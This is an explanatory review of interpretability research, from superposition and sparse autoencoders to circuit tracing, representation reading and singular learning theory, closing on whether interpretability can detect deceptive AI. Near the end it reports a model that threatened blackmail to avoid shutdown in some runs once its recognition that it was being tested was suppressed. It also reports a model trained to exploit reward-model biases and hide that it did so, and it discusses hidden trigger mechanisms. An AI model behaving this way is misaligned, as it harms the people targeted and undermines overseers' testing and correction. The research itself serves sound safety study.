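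The same filter fails on the second row. Features 1 and 3 are present, but both come out at zero. Feature 2 comes out at 0.31, or 0.45 after the rescaling, even though it is absent. Neither feature 1 nor feature 3 could cause this alone, because the filter removes the overlap from any single feature. A later layer can't correct the mistake, because the directions of features 1 and 3 add up to exactly the vector that feature 2 would produce at a strength of 0.62. Like the all-plus state in the eight-unit Hopfield network, the false reading of feature 2 results from a combination of parts that each work properly.

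Training leaves such errors in place because they are rare. If each feature is independently present in 5% of inputs, about 1% of inputs contain exactly two features with an absent one between them. If each is present in one input in a thousand, only about five inputs in a million do, so random testing would hardly ever find one.

A real layer has thousands of dimensions, enough for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. Any two features should therefore interfere far less than in the pentagon. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in large networks too, but doubted that the neat geometry would carry over.

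Elhage and colleagues cared about superposition mainly because of safety. If researchers could list every feature in a network, they could make claims about everything the network might do, including things nobody had thought to test. One such claim might be that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. Elhage and colleagues did not expect to show that a network has no deception feature at all, because any network that represents the world will probably represent deception too. They also rejected the easier route of studying only the features that occur together on some narrow kind of input. Such features often interfere little with one another, but a useful safety claim has to hold for all inputs, including unfamiliar ones.

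Researchers saw two main ways to get around superposition. They could train networks that do not have it, or take an ordinary network and recover its features afterwards. They could also combine the two approaches.

### Recovering the features

Sparse autoencoders do the second. To make one, researchers first run a network on a large amount of text and record the activation vector a of some layer at each word. They then train a small second network on these vectors. It has two stages:

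- The encoder computes f = ReLU(Wₑa + bₑ). The list f has many more entries than a, and each entry stands for a candidate feature.
- The decoder computes â = W_d f + b_d, an attempt to rebuild a. Each column of W_d is the direction of one candidate feature, and together the columns form the dictionary.

Training adjusts both stages to make the following quantity small:

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the candidate features and so pushes most of them to zero on any given word. The researcher chooses λ, and a higher value gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. The decoder directions also have to keep a fixed length, because training could otherwise shrink the penalty just by making f smaller and the directions longer. After training, people or language models label each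 feature based on the texts that activate it.

In the pentagon network, if feature 1 points along the first unit's axis, feature 2 alone produces the activations (0.31, 0.95). Both units are active, and the feature can't be identified from either one alone. An encoder with the five pentagon directions and the right bias turns these two numbers into five, of which only the second is above zero. The decoder then multiplies feature 2's direction by that number and recovers (0.31, 0.95).

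The autoencoder also gets the case with features 1 and 3 wrong. It can rebuild that vector perfectly from features 1 and 3 at strength 1 each, or from feature 2 at strength 0.62. With λ at 0.1, the true explanation has a penalty of 0.2 and the false one a penalty of 0.062, so training favours the false one. This case is extreme because it has only two dimensions, but the sparsity penalty also favours short explanations in large networks, and these are not always true. Researchers have since measured several other ways in which sparse autoencoders fail.

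By the middle of 2024, as Barez and colleagues recount, researchers were using dictionary learning to extract features from networks with billions of parameters, a scale that was out of reach in 2020. The resulting dictionary is a single set of features meant to describe one layer across all inputs, and different inputs activate different features. Neither the dictionary nor the list of features active on a given input shows how the features affect each other.

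### Tracing one answer

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic mapped the connections between features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. It learns to produce the output of a transformer's layers of ordinary units from their input, rather than rebuild the activations at one point. Each of its features takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Training again balances reconstruction error against a sparsity penalty. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer test model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models at the time.

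Replacing those layers with the transcoder, while leaving the attention modules unchanged, gives a replacement model. It computes with features that people can try to label, so it would be an intelligible copy of the whole network if it behaved identically, which it does not yet do. The best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original on half of a varied set of prompts, from which the researchers had removed the easiest.

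For any one prompt, the researchers could make the replacement model's output match the original's exactly. They ran the original model on the prompt, measured the replacement's error at every step and added it back as a correction. They also fixed the attention patterns at the values the original had used. Because these changes force the outputs to match, the match is not evidence that both models work in the same way.

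This simplifies the effect of one feature on another to a product. If feature s has activation aₛ and the weight from s to t is w, then s contributes aₛ × w to t, and the contributions from all earlier features and corrections add up to t's total input. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows leading from the words of the prompt to the answer. A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it. Removing nine-tenths of the nodes typically lost only about a fifth of the behaviour explained.

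One graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some features respond to numbers ending in 6 and others to numbers ending in 9. Together they activate a feature for "6 plus 9", which promotes answers ending in 5. Other features respond to the rough size of the two numbers and produce an estimate of around 92. The number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Like the small transformer that learned modular addition, the model does not carry digits as a person would.

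Ameisen and colleagues checked the graph by intervening in the original model. When they reversed the activations of the "ends in 6" features, the last-digit pathway collapsed but the estimate of size stayed mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 plus 9. Making the same change to the "ends in 9" features should have given 92, with the last digit of 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed what each pathway does, but not the exact result of altering it.

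The "6 plus 9" feature also has a mathematical explanation. A feature's total input here is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. A feature that detects "the sum is 5" must be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both totals must be above its threshold. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 are made up of the same four contributions, paired differently, so at least one of them must also be above the threshold, although neither sum is 5. No feature can therefore detect a sum in one step, and the network needs an intermediate step such as "6 plus 9". This argument derives a conclusion about every possible pair of numbers from the rule each part follows. According to the building-up view, networks in general can be explained this way.

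An attribution graph describes only one prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues also looked for connections that hold across prompts. They examined the fixed weights between transcoder features, but many of these were misleading, because features that never occur together can still have overlapping directions and therefore large weights between them. When the researchers kept only features that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99, most of the remaining connections made sense, and together they formed a general version of the graph for 36 + 59. The method can therefore be extended from one input to a family of inputs, but someone has to choose the family first.

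Other work suggests that circuits recur across prompts. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, by the software developer Simon Willison, summarises a companion study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind, have replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps.

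Attention is a large part of what the graphs leave out. Because the researchers fix the attention patterns, a graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why. For example, when the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph showed almost no influence from the word "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affected where the model directed its attention.

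The graphs can also hide interactions among features. The researchers gave a model the puzzle "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and traced its computation with two kinds of transcoder. An older kind, with separate features for each layer, showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer kind merged these repeated steps into a few early features, which simplified the graph but removed the mutual reinforcement. If the original network works by mutual reinforcement, the simpler graph omits the kind of interaction that a collective property depends on.

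Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change in the original network and in its corrected replacement, then compared the effects. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew with every further layer.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights themselves, whereas a transcoder only imitates their effect. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first method of this kind. It treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and writes that vector as a sum of components, with as few as possible needed for any one input. Each component was as large as the whole network, so the method took too much memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the memory needed by splitting each table of weights into the simplest possible pieces, called rank-one subcomponents.

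Such a piece reads from one direction and writes to one direction. In the layer from the rabbit and turtle example, a picture of a rabbit gave the activations (4, 3), along the direction (0.8, 0.6), and a picture of a turtle gave (3, −4), along (0.6, −0.8). Suppose the next table of weights has the rows (1.4, −0.2) and (0.2, 1.4). None of these four weights has an obvious connection to either animal, but the table is the sum of two pieces that do. One reads the rabbit direction and writes (1, 1), and the other reads the turtle direction and writes (1, −1). For the rabbit picture, the first piece alone gives the same output as the full table, (5, 5), because the second piece reads zero. For the turtle picture, the second piece alone gives the full table's output, (5, −5).

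There are many ways to write a table as a sum of pieces, so the method needs a rule for choosing one. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, look for a sum in which only a few pieces matter for any given input. They train a second network to estimate how much each piece matters at each word. If the estimate for a piece is zero, removing that piece should not change the output.

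Suppose two pieces push the output equally hard in opposite directions. Removing only one changes the output, but removing both does not, so both would pass as idle if the removal test took out all the supposedly idle pieces at once. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require the output to stay the same when idle pieces are removed in any combination, in whole or in part. They cannot try every combination, so during training they search for the ones that change the output most.

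Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. Their decomposition uses about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 matter at any one word. All the pieces together perform almost as well as the original model. With only the pieces that matter at each word, performance drops to the level the original had reached after about a tenth of its training. A short search for the most damaging way to remove pieces rated idle finds removals that do moderate harm, and a long search finds removals that wreck the output entirely. Some of the pieces rated idle therefore evidently affect the output, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search would not be desirable.

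Their study of brackets shows that a small circuit can be misleading. After the text "< u , v", the model gives a probability of 0.547 to the closing bracket ">". With a lenient test, which removes all the idle pieces at once, the researchers found a circuit of 14 pieces that predicts the bracket correctly. The stricter test gave a far more complex graph, which includes a group of pieces from the second layer's attention module. Removing this group from the original model cuts the probability to 0.015, but removing it from the graph under the lenient test did not make the prediction any worse. Anyone relying on the lenient test would therefore have wrongly concluded that an essential part of the mechanism did nothing.

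They also rewrote one piece by hand so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". The edit worked, but it had some side effects on other text. A conventional method, which trained a small addition to the weights on 947 examples, had fewer.

Parameter decomposition makes a stronger claim about the whole network than an attribution graph does. Apart from the tables that convert words to vectors and back, its pieces and a small remainder add up exactly to the network's weights, whatever the input. The bracket circuit, however, explains only one prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues hope their strict test will make it possible to combine explanations of single inputs into a description of the whole algorithm.

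Breaking a Hopfield network into its parts could still leave much of the work of understanding it undone. The storage formula defines the network's weights as a sum of rank-one pieces, one for each stored pattern, with the diagonal set to zero. A perfect decomposition of the eight-unit network would therefore return the three stored patterns, a correct and complete list of its parts that does not include the eight blends. Finding the blends from the three pieces requires working out what the pieces do in combination, which is feasible for 256 states but not for a language model.

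### Networks designed to be legible

The other way around superposition is to train a network that is easier to read. In OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers forced most of a transformer's weights to zero during training, so that each unit had only a few connections. Then, for each of a set of simple tasks, they removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance, and called the remaining part the circuit for that task. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense transformer that predicts text about equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

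*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers can individually explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such a network, far more than in dense models. Weights of zero need no explanation, so a large share of the network's parameters is accounted for. This finding concerns the network itself rather than a particular prompt, whereas the 16-fold reduction concerns circuits for chosen tasks. But a single weight can belong to many circuits and contribute something different to each, so researchers who could explain every weight would still have to work out how the weights combine.

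Making a network legible can also reduce its performance. Elhage and colleagues expected that a network with a fixed number of units would perform much worse without superposition, because language models seem to have many rare features to store. The developers of a leading model are unlikely to accept that loss. The OpenAI researchers therefore also trained a sparse network alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two sets of activations. They trained the pair so that text prediction still works when some layers come from one network and some from the other. If the translation is accurate, people could study the dense network through the sparse one. However, good performance on ordinary text would not show that the translation preserves a behaviour that ordinary text never triggers.

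Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, want to change the hardware as well. Their starting point is a family of statistical models that simply add up separate effects:

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

If no input changes the effect of another, plotting the function f for each input shows everything the model can do. Real problems usually also need interaction terms, such as g(x₁, x₂), and the number of possible terms grows quickly. A hundred inputs have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Seet and colleagues propose machines whose parts can each do more but exchange less information, with a penalty on every interaction so that training uses one only when its benefit outweighs the penalty.

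Seet and colleagues rely mainly on an analogy and a survey of possible hardware. They cite one experiment on trained networks, in which Liu and colleagues penalised connections between distant units. The networks became more modular and easier to interpret with only a slight loss of performance, but the tasks were small. Seet and colleagues expect localised machines to compete with today's networks only on smaller datasets. In the purely additive model, knowing the parts is the same as knowing the whole because the parts do not interact, but a model without interactions cannot learn language.

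## The view that the whole network must be studied directly

If most of what a language model does depends on interactions between its parts, a list of those parts may be the wrong place to start. Some researchers start instead with a quantity that describes a whole layer or network, and study how it changes with the input, the weights or the data. It is difficult to find quantities that are as informative about a network as pressure is about a gas.

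### Cells or populations

Neuroscientists have long had a similar disagreement about brains. The Sherringtonian view is that thinking should be explained by tracing which nerve cells excite or inhibit which others, as Charles Sherrington did for reflexes. The Hopfieldian view is that the joint activity of many cells should be treated as a point in a space with one axis per cell, and thinking explained by how that point moves. This view is named after the same John Hopfield, but it covers much more than his network.

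Hopfieldians accept that cells and connections produce the population's activity, but give them a secondary role in the explanation. In the eight-unit network, recall of a damaged pattern can go wrong because the starting state lies on a ridge between two valleys. Although the weights account for the ridge, the ridge itself would explain the error equally well in a machine built from different elements.

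In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) applied this contrast to AI. They classed mechanistic interpretability as Sherringtonian and cited Anderson in support of studying representations as their own level of analysis. They also thought circuits were unlikely to fully explain a network, even in principle, because some networks keep working after researchers remove entire layers. This evidence is weaker than it seems, since a network with spare circuits would also keep working. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, point out that when several components share a role, removing only one of them may not reveal that role.

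Not all neuroscientists treat the two views as rivals. CCN's *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (2023), which announces a conference discussion, aims to bring them together. It links the rise of the population view to denser recordings and to the many mental phenomena that single cells fail to explain.

### Reading a concept off a layer

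Zou and colleagues modelled their basic method on brain imaging. To find how a network represents honesty, for example, a researcher would take these steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in honesty, for instance by telling the model to be honest in one and dishonest in the other.
2. Run the network on both prompts, record a layer's activation vector at the same word in each, and subtract one vector from the other.
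3. Find the first principal component of these differences, which is the direction along which they vary most. This is the reading vector.
4. Score any new text by the dot product of its activation vector with the reading vector.

Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough to find the direction. The examples do not have to be labelled for this, although a few labels are needed to choose the best layer and to decide which end of the direction means "honest".

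Suppose four pairs of prompts give the differences (3.8, 3.4), (3.8, 3.4), (2.2, 4.6) and (2.2, 4.6) in a layer of two units. Their average is (3, 4). Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first, which here leaves only (0.8, −0.6) and its reverse, at right angles to the direction the four pairs share. For processes such as lying, Zou and colleagues prevent this by reversing every second difference. The average is then zero, and the direction of greatest variation is (0.6, 0.8), which is the shared direction. A new text with activations (2, 1) scores 2.0 along this direction, and one with (−1, −2) scores −2.2.

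Zou and colleagues tried the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The largest Llama 2 chat model, with 70 billion parameters, rated the right answer most likely only 29.9% of the time. When they scored the answers with a reading vector instead, the right answer came out on top between 65.9% and 69.8% of the time, depending on the examples used to find the vector. They concluded that models often give answers that depart from their own internal concept of truth.

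However, the researchers got most of that gain without looking inside the model. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 59.2% when they asked it how true each answer was. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 50.3% when asked and between 49.6% and 54.2% with the reading vectors. A direction that predicts correct answers may also track something that usually accompanies truth, such as what an expert would probably say.

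Zou and colleagues acknowledge that reading alone shows only a correlation. To show that a direction affects the network's behaviour, researchers have to strengthen or suppress the activity along it, or remove the activity and then restore it. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) accordingly divides the field into reading and control. Later work on persona vectors, which represent character traits, uses a similar method.

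The collective quantity here is the position of a whole layer's activation vector along one direction. This position is a property of the layer, not of any single unit, but it doesn't capture changes perpendicular to that direction. It also doesn't show how the network computed the position or what later layers do with it.

### Curved representations

A single direction poorly describes anything the network represents as a curve. The small transformer that learned clock-face addition used waves, which can represent the hours as points on a circle. If hour k has the activations cos(30k°) and sin(30k°), then 2 o'clock is (0.5, 0.87) and 3 o'clock is (0, 1). The step between them is (−0.5, 0.13), while the step from 8 o'clock to 9 is the reverse, (0.5, −0.13).

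When a network represents the hours as points on a circle, contrasting each hour with the next gives no direction for "later", because the steps around the circle cancel out and no direction stands out among them. Moving the activations in a straight line from one hour to another can also produce activations that don't represent any hour. For example, halfway from 12 o'clock to 6, the activations are (0, 0), the centre of the circle.

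A sparse autoencoder might describe the circle with twelve features, one for each hour, much as InceptionV1's curve detectors divide up the angles of a curve. All twelve features could be correct, but the list would not show that they form a ring or that 12 is next to 1. The ring is a collective property of the activation vectors for different inputs. A researcher has to know which inputs to compare to see it, and cannot tell from its shape alone whether the network uses it.

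### A workspace in the middle layers

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic described a small part of activation space that seems to have a special role in the whole network (Gurnee et al., 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). They took the idea from global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised processes run separately in the brain but share a small workspace. Anything that enters the workspace becomes available to all of them, and a person can then report it and reason with it. The researchers looked for something that functions similarly in language models, and took no position on whether the models have experiences.

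They started with what a model is disposed to say. A small change to the activation vector at one layer changes the vector at the final layer, both at that word and at every later word. The table of these rates of change is the Jacobian. The researchers averaged it over word positions and 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the activation vector at the chosen layer and h_final is the vector at the final layer. Multiplying h by J, and then by the matrix the model uses to turn its final vector into word scores, gives a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

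Averaging separates general tendencies from effects that occur only in one context. If a push along some direction raises the score for "eight" by 4 in one context and lowers it by 4 in another, the average effect is zero. If it raises the score for "spider" by 1 in every context, the average is 1.

The lens assigns each word in the vocabulary its own direction in each layer. There are more words than dimensions, so unrestricted mixtures of these directions could reach every point in the space. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points reachable by adding positive amounts of a few word directions, typically no more than 25. An activation vector's J-space component is the point in this set closest to the vector. These components account for less than 10% of the variation in activations.

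The researchers tested whether this small part matters by swapping concepts. They measured how much of the activation vector lay along each of two word directions, then exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the vector alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and "spider" appeared in the lens although it was in neither the text nor the answer. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Such swaps produced the intended answer in 70% of 50 two-step questions.

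A more demanding test compared the J-space component of a concept's representation with the rest of that representation. In one task, the model chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. In the other, it answered two-step questions.

| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's five likeliest words | Two-step answer changed as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Word directions from the lens | 88% | 60% |
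| J-space component of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept | 5% | 28% |

The J-space component accounted for only 6–7% of the concept's variance in the naming task and about 10–15% in the other task. Even the remainder's 28% success rate came mostly through the J-space. When the researchers held the relevant J-space activity at its original values, so that later layers could not write the new concept there, the rate fell to 6%. These interventions are much stronger evidence than a correlation. They also show that a component's share of the variation in a layer can be a poor guide to how much it matters for a particular task.

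Other processing hardly used the J-space. After the model read a passage in Spanish, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. Removing the ten most active word directions across a wide band of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but barely changed scores on sentiment judgement and multiple-choice questions.

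The researchers also tested whether one representation serves many purposes, as the theory requires. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked worst for number words. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or the lens fails to find the right directions for them.

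In one experiment, the researchers blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activations followed the proportions smoothly. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they stayed close to those for one country or the other and switched abruptly at some threshold. A Hopfield network that starts between two memories similarly settles into one of them, but it does so by repeatedly updating the same units.

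The J-space is also relevant to the argument that tests may show only how a model behaves when tested. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never did so in 180 runs, but it said the situation was a test in 71% of them. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens early in the prompt. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. It still declined in the great majority of runs, so its good behaviour did not depend only on recognising the test, but the test without this intervention had made the model look safer than it was.

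The collective quantity in this study is the set of concepts widely available to the rest of the network at a given moment. It leaves out routine processing, which Gurnee and colleagues concede may include a well-practised bad habit. The basic lens also misses concepts that take more than one vocabulary item to name. The study had some outside scrutiny before publication. Two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), mention in their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, that the study was still changing as they wrote, partly in response to their questions.

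### How freely the weights can move

The weights of a trained network stay the same while its activations change with every input. Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, provides a way to measure how tightly the training data constrain those weights. Researchers at Timaeus, an AI safety organisation, have been applying it to language models.

Let L(w) be the average error, or loss, of a network with weights w, and let w* be its trained weights. The weight settings near w* whose loss is within a small amount ε of L(w*) form a region. As ε shrinks, the region's volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, ignoring a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

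The rabbit detector, with weight w₁ for long ears and w₂ for grass, is a simple example. Because every rabbit in training sat on grass, its output is w₁ + w₂ for a rabbit and 0 for a turtle. If half the pictures show rabbits, the average squared error is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)². The settings with an error below ε form a strip along the line w₁ + w₂ = 1, whose width is proportional to the square root of ε. Dividing ε by 100 makes the strip a tenth as wide, so λ is ½.

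If the training pictures had also included rabbits on sand, the data would have determined both weights. The region of small error would then be an oval, and dividing ε by 100 would divide its area by 100, so λ would be 1. In general, λ is half the number of weights if the data determine all of them, and smaller if the data leave some undetermined.

The three versions of the detector, with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), all lie on the same line and have the same coefficient, λ = ½. The coefficient therefore shows that the training data did not fully determine the weights, but not which version the network learned. The learned version determines how the network will respond to a rabbit on sand.

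In a large network, nobody can measure these volumes directly. The standard estimator draws random settings of the weights near w*, with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

and then computes

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the draws − L(w*))

Here n is the number of training examples, and β acts as an inverse temperature, so a larger nβ keeps the draws closer to the lowest loss. The number γ sets how strongly the draws are held near w*. An algorithm produces the draws by repeatedly moving the weights slightly downhill and adding random noise.

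The estimator works because, with a weak tether, each direction in which the loss rises as a square contributes ½ to λ̂, however steep the rise. The same rule appears in the physics of heat, where every such direction has the same average energy. A direction in which the loss rises as a fourth power contributes ¼, and a direction in which the weights can move without changing the loss contributes nothing. The rabbit detector has one direction that contributes ½ and one that contributes nothing, so its total is ½.

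*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) compares the estimates with theoretical values for about 300 deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear function such as ReLU between their layers. Even in these simple networks, the right sampling step size varied with the local shape of the loss.

Ji and colleagues report that researchers have since applied the estimator and related methods to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores other models' answers. They also argue that estimates for models this large may not describe the trained network at all. The usual tether lets the random draws move each weight by several times its own size, which changes the model's predictions. If the tether is strong enough to prevent this, the draws reflect little except the tether.

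To avoid this problem, they used only draws that preserved the predictions. They studied how Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, matches brackets. They compared the geometry of its components with a circuit they had identified separately by intervening on the network. Over 154 stages of training, how steeply the loss rose around a component's weights tended to change with that component's causal effect (median rank correlation 0.51). Much of this correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model, so the result is not strong evidence that the measure can pick out a particular mechanism.

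Ji and colleagues also measured interactions between pairs of components. The rabbit detector illustrates such an interaction. From any point on its line, raising w₁ by 0.4 adds 0.08 to the error, and so does lowering w₂ by 0.4, but making both changes adds nothing. The difference of −0.16 between the combined effect and the sum of the separate effects comes from the interaction between the two weights. In Pythia-1B, such pairwise terms tracked the interactions the researchers saw when they removed two components together. Researchers can therefore measure some of the interactions that a list of components leaves out.

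### Responding to a shift in the data

A magnet's susceptibility is the amount by which its magnetisation changes in a weak magnetic field. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, define a similar quantity for neural networks, with a small change in the data in place of the field. If q is the original mixture of training text and q′ is, say, computer code, the shifted mixture is

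q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′

so h = 0.01 replaces 1% of the original mixture with code. Let φ(w) be some measurable property of a network with weights w, and write ⟨φ⟩ for its average over the random draws just described. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which this average changes with h, divided by nβ:

χ = (1/nβ) × d⟨φ⟩/dh, at h = 0

Measuring this directly would require a new set of draws for every change in the data, but a short calculation avoids that. Let ΔL(w) be the loss on the code minus the loss on the original mixture. The shift changes the total loss from L to L + hΔL, so it multiplies the relative probability of each draw by exp(−nβhΔL), which is close to 1 − nβhΔL when h is small. Recalculating the average with these new probabilities gives

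⟨φ⟩_h ≈ ⟨φ⟩ − nβh(⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩)

The expression in brackets is the covariance of φ and ΔL, which measures how far they rise and fall together. Therefore

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

Four draws are enough to check the result, with nβ = 100 and h = 0.01:

| Draw | φ | ΔL | Relative probability after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 1.221 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.819 |

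The covariance is 0.01, so the formula predicts a susceptibility of −0.01. Recalculating the average of φ with the new probabilities gives 0.190 instead of 0.200, a change of −0.01. So the random variation of the undisturbed network is enough to predict how it would respond to new data.

In their experiments, Baker and colleagues took φ to be the rise in loss when only one component's weights vary. They calculated a susceptibility for each word, or piece of a word, in its context, then subtracted each component's average from these values. A negative result suggests that the component helps the network predict that word in that context, and a positive result suggests that it hinders the prediction.

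They applied this to the 16 attention heads (the separate parts of the attention modules) in a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters. The main pattern in a principal component analysis of the susceptibilities separates the beginnings of words from their endings. It accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second.

The next component separated the heads of the induction circuit from all other heads. This circuit continues repeated sequences, so if "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in a text, it helps the network predict "Potter" after the next "Harry". Earlier researchers had found the circuit's five heads by other means. The same division appeared in four separately trained networks. A third component seemed partly, though less clearly, related to matching brackets. The method thus recovered a known mechanism from the network's overall responses, though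 recognising an unknown one would be harder.

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters. They raised the weight of individual words in their contexts and grouped the words to which the model's components responded similarly. This gave 510 groups that people could interpret, including grammatical patterns, code structure and mathematical notation. Half of them matched features from sparse autoencoders. The agreement is encouraging because the method starts from small changes in the model's weights, while autoencoders start from activations. The remaining groups could be structure that the autoencoders missed or a different way of dividing up the same text.

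Susceptibilities measure a component's linear response to a small shift in the data. They don't capture its response to larger shifts or the steps by which it produces its effect. The method also requires a lot of computation for larger models, because each component needs its own set of samples. Singular learning theory relates these quantities to how well a model generalises on average, but it has no equivalent of the equations of fluid dynamics.

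### Can a summary miss a rare mechanism?

A summary of the whole network may miss a mechanism that matters only in rare cases. In the small transformer's second layer, the component that revealed the induction circuit accounted for only 0.39% of the variance, even though induction is common in ordinary text. A mechanism that responds to a single secret phrase could account for far less.

The local learning coefficient has the same weakness. In Ji and colleagues' formula for a quadratic loss, a direction with curvature μ contributes ½ × κμ/(1 + κμ) to the estimate, where κ depends on the sampler's settings. If κ is 1,000, a mechanism that affects every input and has a curvature of 1 contributes 0.4995. If the mechanism affected only one input in a million, its average curvature would be a millionth as large and it would contribute about 0.0005, too little to distinguish from sampling error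 in a large network.

Defenders of the whole-network approach can reply that researchers choose the shift in the data. If q′ consists entirely of the rare inputs, the susceptibility measures the response to them however uncommon they were in training. This reply works only when someone already suspects what the rare inputs are, for example a particular kind of request, so it does not help with a trigger nobody has thought of.

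A hidden tendency may also affect the network's overall state when nothing has triggered it. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. At the start of its answers, even to questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words in the lens. Neither appeared there in a comparison model without the hidden objective. But the researchers knew which words to look for, and the training had apparently given the model a persistent representation of its objective. A mechanism that is inactive until a secret phrase triggers it may leave no such trace before then.

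## The view that control need not wait for full understanding

Some researchers doubt that control has to wait for a full understanding of a network, whether that comes from studying its parts or the whole. They expect partial knowledge, external tests and limits on what a system can do to provide useful control sooner.

This view fits a common engineering sense of "control". *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than a hundred people, defines control as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed, often in a feedback loop. A person can do this without knowing why the system acted as it did. Most of the disagreement is about bounding the system's behaviour in untested conditions, which is harder.

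### One layer among several

Neel Nanda runs a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In May 2025 he published *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He was responding to Amodei's essay and to a belief he had once held, that looking inside a network is the only reliable way to detect deception. The usual argument is that a deceptive system can fake its answers much more easily than its internal processing. Nanda accepts that behaviour is weak evidence, but he complains that people who make this argument judge the flaws of behavioural tests more strictly than those of interpretability.

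He considers those flaws serious. Researchers' tools miss some features and lead them to misread others, and there is no true account of the network to check the results against. Networks also seem to contain a long tail of messy special-case rules alongside their neater mechanisms. The hardest problem is proving that something is absent. Finding a mechanism for deception would tell researchers something important, but if they find none, they may simply have missed it. Nobody knows whether ruling out such a mechanism would require understanding 90% of the network or 99.99%.

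To get round this, one commenter on the essay proposed that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deception in it. Another replied that, as far as he knew, no explanation had accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it was meant to explain. Nanda worried that a reconstruction might carry over things nobody had understood, for instance in the exact values of its activations. The proposal is sound in principle but far from practical. Even the replacement model that Ameisen and colleagues built often failed to match the original.

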